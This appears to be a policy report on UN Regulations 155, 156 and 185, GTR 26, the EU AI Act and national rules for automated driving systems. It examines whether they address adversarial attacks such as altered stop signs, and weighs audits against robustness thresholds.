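UN Regulations 155 and 156 are binding in countries that apply them. They form part of type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it.

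Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding, treating and monitoring cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. An authority audits these processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks of each vehicle type and show how it has reduced them.

It is less clear whether Regulation 155 covers a sticker on a stop sign. Its text on EUR-Lex defines cyber security as protecting vehicles and their functions "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Stolen signing keys and tampered updates clearly fall under this definition, but a sticker changes only the sign, and the camera records it correctly. A cautious manufacturer would include such attacks in its assessment because they threaten a vehicle function, but another could argue they fall outside the regulation's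 scope.

Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle runs, and determine whether an update affects an approved function. If it does, the manufacturer must involve the approval authority before release.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a document on AI in vehicle safety systems. According to this document, retraining a neural network produces a new system version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again before a controlled update under Regulation 156. The document also rules out models that continue to learn on the road.

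### The automated driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body for vehicle standards, adopted two parallel regulations on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes their technical requirements as the same.

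Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, which means Level 3 and above. Driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is outside their scope.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which covers how the company assigns responsibility, handles risks and learns from failures. An assessor audits this system. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, the safety case must show that the automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

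Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a June proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. This documentation would help an assessor judge whether tests in simulated fog, for example, can support a claim about performance in real fog.

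After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission has studied measurements that could give early warning of danger, using a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. However, if an automated vehicle calculates distances from its own object list, it records no distance to a pedestrian it has missed. Such monitoring therefore needs an independent check on perception.

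Vehicles also have to store data about safety-relevant events. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party later revised the proposal, so manufacturers should take the figure from the final text. At 50 km/h, the seven seconds before an event cover 97 metres, enough to show a sign that the taxi misread. The images would not show whether other taxis had read the same sign correctly that morning, and an investigator needs to know this to distinguish an attack from an ordinary error.

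### When the two instruments take effect

Press reports differ on when the rules enter into force. UN News (2026) put the date roughly a month after adoption, while a UNECE official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027.

The official United Nations (2026) notification of Regulation 185, dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

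NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the vote itself establishes the GTR, so it has existed since June, with no waiting period. But manufacturers have no duties under it until a country includes it in national law, and each country sets its own timetable.

### What the new rules require on AI and attacks

The accounts by Inside Global Tech and AUTOCRYPT mention no numerical robustness limit for neural networks and no test with adversarial patches. AUTOCRYPT describes a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. Attacks on stop signs have been published for years, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that an altered sign is unforeseeable, but it remains unclear how many attacks the manufacturer has to test.

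The comparison with a human driver could set a demanding standard for handling attacks. A careful driver recognises a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it, so a taxi that drives past the sign performs worse than that driver. If the authority instead compares average risk over all driving, such signs hardly affect the result because they are so rare. The safety case should therefore state which comparison it makes.

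For cybersecurity, AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156, which leaves the question about stickers unresolved. Draft guidance could leave a similar gap in reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. Altering a sign does not tamper with a control unit, so a manufacturer might report a resulting crash without classifying it as an attack.

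WP.29's experts have postponed some AI questions to a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029. One concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan's paper on these systems lists concerns about limited insight into the model's decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. All three would make a safety case harder to build. For example, if the model produces no object list, a team could not correct it and replay the event.

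The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, which would add audited processes for data, model development and change control. The aim is to avoid separate AI tests for each product and new approvals for model updates. This would speed up corrections, but the public would depend more on the manufacturer's own regression tests.

### Positions in four jurisdictions

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out type-approval rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the new UN regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.

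Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and it names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats. But under Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, Article 15 and most of the Act's other provisions do not apply directly to vehicles covered by the two main EU type-approval regulations, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, because both are listed in Section B of Annex I.

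Articles 107 and 109 of the Act instead amend those two regulations to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts further rules under them for AI safety components. Article 15 can therefore influence future vehicle rules, but it does not itself oblige the manufacturer of a type-approved taxi to pass a robustness test. Manufacturers should check the current text for amendments since 2024.

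In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking type approval, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems was in force. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR in January. In July it opened a comment period, running until July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management.

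According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that a national regulation would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. A safety case written for Europe may therefore not be enough in China. China also has mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates.

The United Kingdom is a party to the 1958 Agreement and passed its own Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act creates a national authorisation scheme and requires safety principles based on careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

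### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Legal force | Stage covered | Natural shift | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | AI requirements to operation | Central to the method | None in Hawkins's example |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Whole life of the product | The safety case must address it | Security forms part of the argument, without a pass mark |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary | Design, verification and validation | Part of validation across the ODD | Cybersecurity considered alongside safety |
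| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where applied | Whole life | Not its subject | Covers cyber threats; unclear for altered signs |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where applied | Software updates | Only if an update affects an approved function | Protects updates from tampering |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding where applied, from about 30 January 2027 | Development, approval and service | Foreseeable conditions in the ODD | Relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity; no patch test mentioned by AUTOCRYPT |
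| GTR 26 | None until a country adopts it | Same as Regulation 185 | Same | Same |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | Type approval of fully automated vehicles | Conditions in the approved ODD | Cybersecurity rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Indirect for type-approved vehicles | Future vehicle rules | Robustness to errors and faults | Names poisoning and adversarial examples |

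### Can an audit replace a robustness threshold?

The UN rules depend mainly on the quality of the manufacturer's processes and arguments. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describes them as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft does not set a single performance metric.

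This approach makes sense partly because stopping distances vary between vehicles. With braking at 5 m/s², a shuttle at 30 km/h stops in about 7 metres and a taxi at 110 km/h in 93 metres, so a single required detection distance would be too strict for the shuttle or too lax for the taxi. Manufacturers can also train their systems to pass a fixed test, and the LGS defence could have met a legal threshold based on fixed patches even though an adaptive attacker easily defeats it. An audit can also examine things that performance tests tend to miss, such as who could change the labels.

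But an audit can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its detector in fog without showing that the detector works in fog. If two manufacturers follow the same procedure, but one accepts a miss rate of 0.1% and the other accepts 1%, both could pass the audit, even though the second company's taxis would miss ten times as many pedestrians. Comparison with a competent and careful human driver doesn't determine which rate is acceptable, because draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain for themselves how they determine what such a driver would achieve.

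The rules also need better links between requirements and assessment provisions. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper identifying requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Until experts resolve these mismatches, two authorities could examine the same safety case differently. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

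Thresholds would have to apply to each condition separately, because a good average can hide poor detection in fog. A regulator could set a minimum detection rate at the vehicle's stopping distance for darkness, rain and each approved level of fog, which would allow for different speeds and operational design domains. It could also require enough independent encounters to support the measured rate.

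Such a minimum is much less useful for attacks, because the success rate depends on how hard the tester tries. A regulator could instead set a minimum for the test itself, such as a stated number of adaptive white-box attacks on the complete vehicle. Independent testers should run the test, because a manufacturer could otherwise make its vehicle look safer by searching less thoroughly for successful attacks. The audit would check that the manufacturer acts on the results.
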